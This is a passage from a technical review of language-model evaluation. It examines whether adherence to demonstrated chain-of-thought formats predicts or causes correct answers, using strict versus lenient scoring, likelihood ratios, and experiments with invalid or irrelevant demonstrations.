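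Llama's lenient accuracy varies by only 2.2 points across the five prompts, even though its correlation with adherence is +0.89. From one demonstration to sixteen, adherence rises by 86.3 points and strict accuracy by 68.2, but lenient accuracy rises by only 1.3. The correlation can still be high because the coefficient measures how closely points follow a line, whether the line is steep or nearly flat. It passes the usual significance test, which requires 0.878 with five points, but most of it comes from the prompt with a single demonstration. Without that prompt, r falls to 0.55.

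The number of demonstrations changes along with adherence in these comparisons, and more examples could affect the reasoning in other ways. Adding the written instruction changes adherence while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed. With one demonstration, the instruction raised Qwen's adherence from 3.5% to 99.3% and its strict accuracy from 3.0% to 83.3%, but its lenient accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. Llama's adherence rose from 12.7% to 98.3% and its lenient accuracy from 78.0% to 79.6%. Getting nearly every output into the required form therefore changed the share of problems solved by a few percentage points at most.

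### Differences that lenient reading does not remove

Some of the differences between prompts in this experiment are not due to scoring. Pushkin and colleagues also ran the models with no demonstrations, both with the bare problem and with "Let's think step by step" added:

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best lenient result with GSM8K demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
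| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |

The last column includes the prompts with the written instruction. Mathstral's best result with demonstrations is about 10 points below its result with the problem alone. Strict scoring can't explain the gap, because the few-shot result was already scored leniently. Demonstrations that Mathstral had written itself gave 81.6% to 83.6%, so the style of the GSM8K solutions seems to have lowered its score. A format can evidently affect how many problems a model solves, though here the model did worse when shown the format.

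If the researchers had searched the zero-shot outputs for the hash signs, they would probably have found very few and scored the best prompts in the study as among the worst. Correlating adherence with strict accuracy across all the prompts, including the zero-shot ones, would have given an even more misleading result.

It is easy to treat strict figures as the standard ones, and Pushkin and colleagues do so in their own paper. Their table includes a lenient result of 87.6% for Qwen with GSM8K demonstrations, 1.0 point below its 88.6% for the bare problem. Yet they write that Qwen reached no more than 83.4% with those demonstrations, whichever way they extracted the answers. That figure is Qwen's best strict result, and it puts the gap at 5.2 points.

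### Strict reading in other evaluations

Similar errors occur with other models and tasks, including some of the strongest current models. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, tested Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains. On GSM8K with chain-of-thought demonstrations, it scored 2.1% under the strict rule and 50.8% under a lenient one that searched the whole response. The strict rule found no answer in 97.5% of the outputs. Manik and Wang sensibly use the lenient score only to diagnose failures, since a rule that searches a long response for a likely answer may credit a number that the model later rejected. They also treat the strict failures as a real defect for anyone who needs a program to read the output, which is fair, but 2.1% is a very poor estimate of how many problems the model can solve.

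*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) is a competition based on linguistics olympiad problems, in which a missing line can shift every later answer out of position. Lightly cleaning up the outputs raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, without changing the scores of outputs that were already correctly formatted. Better models do not necessarily follow a format more reliably, so formatting errors can distort comparisons between models as well as between prompts.

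The best evidence that strict rules reject right answers comes from human checks. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) required answers in a typeset box and scored them both strictly and by content. Three of the researchers then checked a sample without seeing how either rule had scored it. The sample included 215 outputs from GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, that the strict rule had marked wrong and the content rule right. The researchers judged 98.1% of these to be right. The sample was mostly outputs on which the two rules disagreed, so it can't show how common such cases are. They were certainly common for one large Qwen model, which left out the box in 31,129 of 38,251 outputs when asked for the answer alone on GSM8K.

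If strict reading misses more right answers under some prompts than others, it also exaggerates how much accuracy depends on the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The standard deviation was about half a point when another language model judged the written answers. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. A carefully written program can therefore be enough for mathematics, and a regular expression does not necessarily produce a false correlation.

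### Errors from lenient rules, and errors in the other direction

A more permissive scoring rule can be less accurate. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K outputs with three programs. A strict rule that looked for the hash signs gave 87.87%, and a rule that took the last number gave 90.37%. The third rule, which tried the widest range of answer forms, looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation before falling back on the last number. It often picked up a number from the middle of the working and gave 54.59%, marking 472 fewer of the 1,319 outputs correct than the last-number rule did.

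A permissive rule's errors can also create a correlation. The rule is less likely to misread an output with a single equation and a standard ending than a long solution with many intermediate results. If the long solutions are also the ones that depart from the demonstrations, these errors alone will make them seem less accurate. Both strict and permissive rules need to be checked against answers marked by people.

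Scoring can also penalise outputs for following the prompt. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt asked models to cite a source after the answer, but the scoring program treated the citation as part of the answer. Without a hint, 154 of 400 responses counted as correct. With a wrong hint, none did, so the hint seemed to have lowered accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. When the researchers deleted the citation marker and ran the same program again, all 800 responses were correct. Every response originally marked wrong had given the right answer in the requested format. Scoring this way would make the correlation between adherence and accuracy negative.

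### When presentation changes the score without a text search

Presentation can affect a score even when no answer has to be extracted from text. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, by comparing the probabilities of the option letters as the next token. The models wrote no chain. Llama-3.2-3B scored 88.5% with no demonstrations and 67.7% with two solved examples written directly above the question. Presenting the same two examples as earlier turns of a conversation raised its accuracy from 67% to 89% with the options in their original order. The accuracy of Falcon3-3B, a model of similar size, hardly changed.

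The drop was large enough to change which model looked better. Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B without demonstrations and 16.6 points ahead with two. The conversation result doesn't suggest that Llama learned more science from the same two examples. It is unclear whether the original layout made the model worse at choosing an answer or only made the letter probabilities a poor guide to what it would have answered. Letter probabilities can mislead. In a test by Verma on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a Qwen3-14B model scored 77.2% when it wrote out its answers. It scored 21.1% when a program compared the letters' probabilities at the first position after the prompt, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

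Even the order of the examples can affect accuracy. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five MMLU examples in five different orders, and accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Since only the order changed, neither the knowledge in the examples nor the format they demonstrated can explain the difference. A study with few prompts could easily mistake an effect this large for an effect of following the demonstrated format.

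### What a study needs to report

A study of format and accuracy should report adherence, strict accuracy and lenient accuracy for every prompt. If strict accuracy rises with adherence while lenient accuracy stays flat, as with Qwen in the experiment by Pushkin and colleagues, the gain comes from more answers being readable to the strict scorer. If both rise by similar amounts, the scoring rule doesn't explain the gain, although the prompts may still differ in other ways. Results can also fall in between. When Manik and Wang let four models reason briefly on ARC-Challenge and then required a fixed final line, average strict accuracy rose from 57.9% to 89.3%. A second program, with different rules for finding the answer, recorded a smaller increase, from 72.9% to 92.0%. Part of the strict gain probably came from the final line making answers easier to find, but most of it remained under the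 second program.

Researchers should report the share of outputs that reach the length limit with these figures, because no reading rule can recover an answer the model never wrote. Those who count unreadable answers as wrong should at least say how many there were. *Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) counts them as wrong and recommends reporting compliance alongside accuracy, since a fall in multiple-choice scores with chain-of-thought prompting could reflect either worse reasoning or a failure to give one clear option. For the GSM8K correlation, lenient accuracy and the number of unfinished outputs under each of the five to seven prompts would be enough to test premise (3).

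## Whether adherence picks out the right answers under one prompt

A correlation across prompts can hold under lenient reading without settling premise (4), which compares outputs under the same prompt. Even a perfect correlation can leave that premise unsettled, as in these invented results for three prompts, each tried on the same 100 questions.

| Prompt | Outputs that follow the format | Right answers | Right among those that follow | Right among the rest |
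|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 28 of 70 (40%) |
| B | 60 | 60 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| C | 90 | 80 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Across the prompts, the correlation between adherence and accuracy is exactly 1, but within each prompt, following the format doesn't predict whether an answer is right. The correlation would also be 1 if, under prompt C, 78 of the 90 outputs that follow the format were right (87%) and 2 of the other 10 were right (20%). Following the format would then predict right answers quite well under that prompt.

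The totals do limit how accurate each group can be. If 90 of 100 outputs follow the format and 80 of the 100 answers are right, at least 70 of the 90 must be right, so their accuracy lies between 78% and 89%. The accuracy of the other 10 could be anything from 0% to 100%. So when nearly every output follows the format, those that follow it can't be much more accurate than average, but departing from it could still be strong evidence that an answer is wrong.

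### The likelihood ratio

A convenient measure of how much a feature says about an answer is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the feature appears in outputs with right and wrong answers:

LR = P(feature | right) / P(feature | wrong).

Under prompt C as tabulated, 72 of the 80 right outputs and 18 of the 20 wrong ones follow the format. Both shares are 90%, so the ratio is 1, which means that following the format is uninformative about whether an answer is right. With the other split, the shares are 97.5% and 60%, so the ratio is 1.63. Departing from the format then has a ratio of 0.06, because 2.5% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones depart from it.

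Multiplying the ratio by the odds that an answer is right before looking at its format gives the odds after looking. Under prompt C, the starting odds are 80 to 20, or 4. With the other split, an output that follows the format has odds of 4 × 1.63 = 6.5, which is the 87% above, and one that departs from it has odds of 0.25, or 20%.

### An estimate for the answer line

Real data allow a similar calculation for the answer line. Rearranging the formulas for strict and lenient accuracy gives

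accuracy among followers = strict accuracy / adherence,

accuracy among the rest = (lenient accuracy − strict accuracy) / (1 − adherence).

The percentages below are new calculations from the GSM8K averages that Pushkin and colleagues published. Adherence again means the share of outputs with a valid answer under strict reading.

| Demonstrations | Qwen: share departing | Right if followed | Right if departed | Llama: share departing | Right if followed | Right if departed |
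|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 86% | 87% | 87.3% | 83% | 77% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 84% | 86% | 35.7% | 80% | 77% |
| 4 | 39.9% | 88% | 87% | 10.0% | 81% | 73% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 87% | 84% | 2.4% | 80% | 58% |
| 16 | 4.6% | 85% | 74% | 1.0% | 80% | 50% |

In nine of the ten rows, following the demonstrated ending predicts very little about whether the answer is correct, with a likelihood ratio between 0.84 and 1.08. The ratio is 1.42 in the remaining row, Llama with one demonstration.

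Departing from the demonstrated ending becomes a sign of a wrong answer once few outputs do it. Departing has a likelihood ratio of 0.52 for Qwen with sixteen demonstrations and 0.35 for Llama with eight. The same change occurs in Mathstral with fewer demonstrations. With one demonstration, 17.3% of its outputs depart from the ending, and 66% of these are correct, compared with 74% of the other outputs. With two demonstrations, only 2.0% depart, and 40% of these are correct, compared with 73% of the others.

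This is probably because outputs depart from the format for different reasons after one demonstration than after sixteen. After one, Qwen mostly keeps its usual way of ending a solution, which is unrelated to whether the solution is right. After sixteen, it almost always copies the hash signs, and the few outputs without them may be ones where something else went wrong, such as a solution that never finished. Hard problems could also cause both the odd ending and the wrong answer. Pushkin and colleagues do not sort these outputs by cause, so these explanations are guesses.

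Even where departing from the demonstrated ending is a fairly strong sign that an answer is wrong, few wrong answers depart from it. Out of every 100 answers from Llama with eight demonstrations, about 20 are wrong, and only one of those departs from the ending. Discarding every answer that departs from it would raise the accuracy of the rest from 79.8% to 80.3%. For Qwen with sixteen demonstrations, the same rule would raise accuracy from 84.5% to 85.0%.

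### How far to trust the estimates

The formulas assume that strict and lenient reading agree on outputs that follow the ending, but the two would disagree if the model changed a right answer to a wrong one in the second turn. If this happened in half a percent of outputs with eight demonstrations, the true accuracy of Llama's outputs that depart from the ending would be 79% instead of 58%. Departing from the ending would then no longer be a warning of a wrong answer.

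The prompts with a written instruction give some evidence against an error that large. With eight demonstrations, the strict rule could not read 0.5% of Llama's outputs, and lenient reading raised accuracy by 0.3 points. Even if all the unreadable outputs were right, the second turn can have introduced only about 0.2 points more errors than it corrected. An error of that size would raise the 58% to 67%, still well below 80%.

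Rounding also makes the accuracy figures less certain when few outputs depart from the format. Because the published figures have one decimal place, the 58% could be anywhere from 53% to 64%, and the 50% for sixteen demonstrations anywhere from 38% to 63%. Some of Mathstral's departing outputs probably contained no answer. With two demonstrations, 0.6% of its outputs had no valid answer even under lenient reading. Leaving these out would raise the departing group's accuracy from 40% to 57%.

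Whether breaking the format predicts a wrong answer or a right one also depends on what the format requires. Ariel and colleagues told 29 models to give only the final answer without working, and many outputs did not comply. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, outputs longer than 16 tokens were right 38.0% of the time. When the researchers began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens, accuracy on the same questions was 17.7%. Outputs that kept to 16 tokens did no better than such forced answers (24.3% against 27.9%). The format came from an instruction rather than demonstrations, but breaking it clearly went with better answers, presumably because the format ruled out the reasoning that the problems needed.

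### No measurement for a full step pattern

These estimates cover only the answer line, not the steps above it. No study appears to have compared, under one prompt, the accuracy of outputs that do and don't follow a full demonstrated step pattern. Yang and colleagues correlate prompt averages. Their entropy result does compare right answers with wrong ones, but it concerns the model's probabilities, which a reader can't see in the text. Their test classifies every output as adherent or not, and every output is also marked right or wrong, so cross-tabulating the two under GSM8K's own prompt would fill much of the gap.

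Ye and Durrett (2022) reported an extreme case in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. They gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, sixteen demonstrations of a made-up reading task. Each question lists facts about several people and asks, for example, who hangs out with a student. The demonstrated explanation names the student and then the friend, as in "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." InstructGPT's explanations always followed this format, but its answers were right only 55% of the time when the answer came before the explanation and 58% when it came after. Because right and wrong answers came with the same format, following it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and did not help predict which answers were right.

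*Pramana* (2026) has the opposite problem. It describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a few dozen solutions in a six-part template from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic. The model answered all ten test problems correctly, although only four outputs passed the check for the complete template, so there were no errors for adherence to predict. The test is very small and the model learned the format through training, but the result shows that a model can skip parts of an elaborate format and still answer correctly.

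### Checking what the explanation says

Ye and Durrett found that the content of an explanation predicted a correct answer much better than its format did. They judged whether each explanation was factual, meaning the supplied text supported it, and consistent, meaning the answer followed from it. Besides the made-up task, they used Adversarial HotpotQA, a set of questions about several paragraphs, some of them misleading. The demonstrated format for this task is "First, ... Second, ... The answer is ...". One InstructGPT output follows it perfectly and correctly names an author's best-known manga, but says that the series has 64 chapters. The text says it has 24, and the 64 comes from a sentence about a different title.

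Their published percentages are enough to work out likelihood ratios, again as new calculations. Each row has 250 questions and a single prompt.

| Task and order | LR of a factual explanation | LR of a consistent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up task, answer first | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Made-up task, explanation first | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial HotpotQA, answer first | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adversarial HotpotQA, explanation first | 2.0 | 1.2 |

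The best case is the made-up task with the answer first, where 93% of the answers with factual explanations were right, compared with 14% of the others. Ye and Durrett used this to choose among InstructGPT's five most probable answers. They went through them in turn and took the first one with a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

A factual explanation does not guarantee a right answer. On Adversarial HotpotQA, with the explanation placed before the answer, 76% of answers with factual explanations were right, compared with 6% of those with nonfactual ones. Checking the facts also takes more work than checking the format, because it requires the source text. The fixed format did help on the synthetic task, where the sentences were so uniform that a program could check the facts exactly.

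### Planning, doubt and other visible behaviours

More recent work uses no demonstrations and looks for features that a reader might notice in any chain. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label behaviours in 15,282 chains. Of these, 8,282 came from eight text-only models answering questions in logic, mathematics and general knowledge. The behaviour closest to a tidy layout is planning, which they define as breaking the problem into explicit sub-steps. The ratios below are calculated from their figures for the text-only models.

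| Behaviour | In right chains | In wrong chains | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 86.9% | 69.1% | 1.26 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 27.9% | 18.2% | 1.53 |
| Considering alternatives | 22.2% | 21.4% | 1.04 |
| Expressing doubt | 20.1% | 30.8% | 0.65 |
| Using the appropriate facts or framework | 93.9% | 15.4% | 6.1 |
| Certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning | 84.7% | 0.6% | over 100 |

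The last two ratios are probably inflated. GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling, which made it less likely to label a wrong chain's confidence as well judged. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label is also rare in lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. But GPT-4o also decided which answers were lucky guesses, and it had access to the same answer key. Planning is less susceptible to this problem because the sub-steps are visible in the text.

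The planning ratio of 1.26 pools different tasks, a weakness that the three invented prompts illustrate. Planning appeared in more than 90% of chains on MATH-500, where the models were right 74% to 81% of the time, and less often on the logic questions, where they were right 54% to 58% of the time. Some of the ratio therefore reflects which questions the models were answering.

Nyandwi and colleagues made a comparison without this weakness, taking eight chains from the same model on each of 250 MATH-500 problems. Within a problem, chains with planning were correct more often by 12 percentage points (95% interval about 3 to 21) for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which is trained to write long chains without being shown how, and by 14 points (4 to 24) for the ordinary version. For each version, only about 70 problems had chains both with and without planning. This is perhaps the best evidence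 that an orderly layout carries some information about whether a single answer is correct, although a chain that is already going well may simply be easier to set out in steps.

Among stronger models, planning is too common to be a useful predictor of correct answers. Of 1,386 responses by seven leading models to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all but 32 had explicit sub-steps. Accuracy was 67.1% with sub-steps and 46.9% without, so their absence predicted lower accuracy, but the likelihood ratio for having them was only 1.02. The presence of an answer line was similarly uninformative once nearly every output contained one.

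### Failed steps, branches and length

Reasoning models write long chains with false starts and changes of direction, which are more informative about correctness than tidiness is. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 chains per question from ten such models, on 300 competition mathematics problems and the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each chain into a graph of steps and mark the steps in attempts that were later abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps that were marked.

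Feng and colleagues subtracted each question's average from both this fraction and correctness before correlating them, so hard questions that produce many false starts and many wrong answers can't create the correlation by themselves. In all ten models, on both sets of questions, chains with fewer failed steps were right more often. Shorter chains and chains with less rechecking also tended to be right more often, but less consistently. None of the stylistic features they tried had a consistent relation to accuracy across models.

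The fraction can help choose between answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, Feng and colleagues sampled 64 chains per problem and took the answer from the chain with the lowest fraction. This was roughly 5% to 13% more accurate than choosing a chain at random. They describe the result as causal evidence, but choosing among finished chains doesn't change the reasoning in them, so the result shows only that the fraction predicts correctness.

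They also took chains that had ended in wrong answers, deleted an abandoned attempt, and let the model continue from there. The success rate rose by 8 to 14 points, depending on the model and which attempt they deleted. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the last abandoned attempt raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. This is better evidence of an effect, but cutting back any failed chain might help, since the cut may remove the error.

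A low fraction of failed steps does not mean that the steps are correct. As Feng and colleagues note, a chain can reach a wrong answer with no failed steps, because the label marks only abandoned attempts. The LaMDA chain about the two recipes would have a fraction of zero.

Chain length is an obvious alternative to these structural measures, and it predicts correctness reasonably well. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones on sets with equal numbers of each. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a classifier using length alone averaged 69.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, while one using the chain's branching, backtracking and checking reached 75.4%. If each classifier's errors fell equally on right and wrong answers, these figures would correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.3 and 3.1.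 Excessive branching was among the patterns associated with wrong answers. Unlike Feng and colleagues, Jiang and Liu's team did not compare chains on the same question, so both classifiers may partly be detecting hard questions.

Behavior late in a chain also seems to matter. In *LongReasonArena* (2025), failed chains went back and forth between wrong results 1.03 times on average, and successful ones 0.2 times. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that new hypotheses appeared on average 47% of the way through wrong chains and 35% of the way through right ones. But in a regression on 500 chains, *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that explicit checking near the beginning and the end was associated with correct answers.

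The relation between chain length and correctness also varies by model and task. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that the shorter responses of reasoning models are more often right, but *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports that one model's success on programming tasks rose with the number of steps (rank correlation 0.79). The relation was weak for other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on hard programming tasks. Anyone judging answers by chain length would first have to find out whether shorter or longer chains are more often right for that model and task.

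## Whether the demonstrated format causes correct answers

Researchers can test premise (5), that the format helps cause correct answers, by changing the demonstrations. If only one part of the demonstrations changes, and the model, questions and scoring rule stay the same, any difference in accuracy beyond chance must come from that part. Question difficulty can't explain the difference, because the model answers the same questions under every prompt. The borrowed prompts in Yang and colleagues' experiment differed in topic, wording and answer type, so the correlation doesn't show which difference mattered.

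These experiments, though, change the output only indirectly, by changing the prompt. If a researcher deletes the equations from the demonstrations, the model may still write its own. Most of the studies report accuracy without measuring whether the model followed the format, so they test whether demonstrating a format helps rather than whether following it helps.

### Two ways a format could raise accuracy

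A demonstrated format could lead the model to write out intermediate steps and reach more right answers. It could also leave the reasoning unchanged and only make the answers readable to the scoring program. Strict accuracy equals *a* × *c*, where *a* is the share of outputs in the demonstrated form and *c* is the share of those that are right. Readability raises *a*, while better reasoning raises *c*. A person who reads the outputs without the scoring program benefits only from better reasoning.

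Some models clearly answer more accurately when they write out steps. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, Kojima and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's zero-shot accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step". In both cases a second prompt asked for the answer in numerals, so easier-to-read answers can explain little of the gain. With a plain "The answer is" as the second prompt, accuracy still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%. The gain depended on wording that encouraged reasoning. "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" gave 72.2%, but "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. None of these prompts demonstrated a format for the model to follow.

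A demonstrated format may also stop a model from writing out its reasoning. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages, models did notably worse on mathematics and science with three answer-only demonstrations than with none. The researchers suspect that the models copied the answer-only format, but wrote out their reasoning when given no demonstrations. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits the results on MultiArith.

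### Demonstrations borrowed from another task

Kojima and colleagues also ran an early test of what models take from demonstrations that contain chains of thought. They placed worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, before math problems from AQuA and MultiArith. AQuA's algebra questions are also multiple-choice, while MultiArith's problems require a numerical answer.

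| Prompt for text-davinci-002 | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| CommonsenseQA demonstrations | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Demonstrations for the task itself | 39.0% | 88.2% |

The borrowed demonstrations added 9.5 points on AQuA and 9.3 on MultiArith. Each task's own demonstrations helped much more on MultiArith than on AQuA, so the borrowed ones gave only 13% of that gain on MultiArith, compared with 57% on AQuA, where the type of answer matched. Kojima and colleagues take this as support for the view that models mostly use demonstrations to infer the repeated format, not the task.

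The scoring could also explain the result, because a model that copied the CommonsenseQA ending and gave a letter would get no credit on MultiArith, even if its reasoning had produced the right number. AQuA and MultiArith also differ in difficulty and many other ways besides answer type, so a better test would have been to give a model the same algebra questions with and without answer options. In any case, the borrowed format did worse on both tasks than "Let's think step by step", which demonstrates no format.

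### Demonstrations with invalid reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested whether the demonstrated reasoning has to be valid by rewriting the eight arithmetic demonstrations by hand with invalid reasoning. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 ("45 - 6 = 39"). This demonstration keeps the question, the opening facts, the answer line and the correct final answer, though one of the other seven invalid chains ends in a wrong answer.

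Text-davinci-002 answered 15.4% of 800 GSM8K questions correctly without demonstrated chains of thought, 48.5% with valid chains and 39.5% with invalid ones. The paper reports that invalid demonstrations achieve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones, but this compares total accuracy, which includes what the model achieves without any chains. Invalid chains produced 73% of the gain that valid chains did on GSM8K, and 76% on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts.

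The remaining difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On GSM8K, exactly one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 196 questions, the valid prompt on 134 and the invalid prompt on 62. If the prompts were equally effective, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 times. The split as a whole shows that validity had some effect, although Wang and colleagues emphasize the 62 questions as a sign that validity has no strong connection with the quality of the answers.

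They then changed other properties of the chains. To break the order, they moved the numbers and phrases around, so that a chain might use a result before calculating it. To remove relevance, they replaced both the numbers and the story. The question about Leah's chocolates then came with a chain about Patricia, who needs to donate 19 inches of hair, and the answer 21. The results on GSM8K for four models were:

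| Model | No chains | Valid | Invalid | Out of order | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

For the first three models, relevance and order mattered far more than validity. But the irrelevant condition changes more than relevance, because 21 is also the wrong answer to the question about Leah. When Wang and colleagues replaced the story but kept the original numbers and the correct answer, text-davinci-002 scored 32.8%. It scored 27.5% when they replaced only the numbers, which also makes the answer wrong. Each change alone lowered accuracy less than both together.

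GSM8K and Bamboogle are only two tasks, and critics thought earlier results of this kind came from tasks that were too few and too easy. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore repeated the test in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, using the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard and Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code. Each prompt had three demonstrations, and every invalid chain still ended in the correct answer. One, about dates, included the step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, "then today is 11/12/2018".

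On average, valid chains scored highest, invalid chains scored slightly lower, and both beat demonstrations that gave only answers. Codex produced an answer under all three prompts on almost every task, so missing answers don't explain the ranking. Results varied widely between tasks, and no type of prompt was best on all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only one model, and they wrote each invalid chain once without trying to improve its results.

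Some reasoning chains that earlier researchers published as valid contain mistakes. One arithmetic demonstration replaces -41 with -61, then multiplies by -3 and gets 123. That is the right answer to the original problem, but -61 times -3 is 183. At least three of the published prompts contained errors like this, so some results usually credited to valid reasoning came from partly invalid demonstrations.

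Their description of the altered chains as "completely illogical" is too strong. In an example about Boolean logic, the invalid chain correctly states which operations come first, then wrongly claims that English does not allow multiple negatives. A model could still learn the right procedure from the correct part.

### Changing the numbers, equations and words

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh altered smaller parts of the demonstrations. Their main model was PaLM-62B, and their results on GSM8K include:

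| Chains in the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Original | 27.4% |
| Numbers replaced with Greek letters | 25.7% |
| Wrong equations, such as "5 + 3 = 7" | 24.4% |
| Words in an unusual order ("With 5 toys, Shawn started") | 23.2% |
| Equations removed, words kept | 21.5% |
| Different people and objects from those in the question | 16.6% |
| Equations only | 10.0% |

The words in the demonstrations mattered, but the specific numbers and the correctness of the sums hardly did. Demonstrations containing only equations worked no better than demonstrations without reasoning chains. In one problem, a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the task is to find how much it will grow in 13. With the original demonstrations, PaLM divided 8 by 4 and multiplied the result by 13 to get 26. With equations only, it skipped the division and wrote "8 * 13 = 104. The answer is 104."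 Another task was to count the legs in a pet shop with 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds. With the equation-only prompt, PaLM counted the animals instead, writing "5 + 2 + 10 = 17".

These outputs follow their demonstrations closely. Each has an equation that produces a new number, followed by the answer line, so each would also pass Yang and colleagues' adherence test. But the answers are wrong, apparently because the demonstrated format left the model no room to work out what the problem required.

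Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh conclude that patterns (equations, in arithmetic tasks) are "necessary but not sufficient". Their GSM8K results support "not sufficient" better than "necessary", because demonstrations without equations kept about two-thirds of the gain from adding chains. Those demonstrations still went from known quantities to a new one in words, as in "then that is 4 more toys", so removing the equations removed only part of the step pattern.

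Validity sometimes matters more than it did on GSM8K. On the Sports questions, PaLM-62B scored 71.1% without chains and 93.7% with them. When the chains named the wrong sport for the activity, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. A Sports chain has to compare the athlete's sport with the activity's sport, and the wrong facts break the connection between that comparison and the answer. But a wrong sum in an arithmetic chain still shows the model what kind of step to take.

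### Why "validity matters little" does not mean "format is enough"

The altered demonstrations in these experiments keep a good deal besides the format:

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | The topic and, for MultiArith, the type of answer | The use of chains before the answer |
| Wang and colleagues, invalid arithmetic chains | The steps after the opening facts and, in one of the eight demonstrations, the final answer | The question, its people and objects, the order of the story, the answer line and, in the other seven demonstrations, the correct answer |
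| Schaeffer and colleagues | One or more steps in each chain | The question, the answer line and the correct answer |
| Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, Greek letters | The symbols that stand for quantities | The wording and the arrangement of the equations |

An invalid chain about Leah's chocolates is still on the question's topic. It also starts from the question's numbers, carries each result into the next step and ends with the right answer. Any of these features could account for the 73% of the gain that remains with invalid demonstrations. The experiment shows that demonstrations can help without being valid, but a different experiment would be needed to show that their format alone is enough.

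The irrelevant chains come closer to that experiment, and the result is negative for three of the four models. The chain about Patricia's hair has tidy equations, correct arithmetic and the usual answer line. With such chains, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0%, less than with no chains. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its outputs and found that 15 contained irrelevant reasoning, often on stock topics such as cats and dogs. The model had copied the irrelevance as well as the layout. Closer copying probably made the answers worse here, although they did not count how many outputs had the full step pattern.

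Given the prompt with invalid demonstrations, text-davinci-002 still nearly always reasoned validly when it reached the right answer. It evidently did not learn from the demonstrations to introduce a number, such as the 6, without deriving it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the reasoning ability it needed and that the demonstrations mainly elicited it. If so, valid steps in the output could be essential to a right answer even though valid steps in the demonstrations are not.

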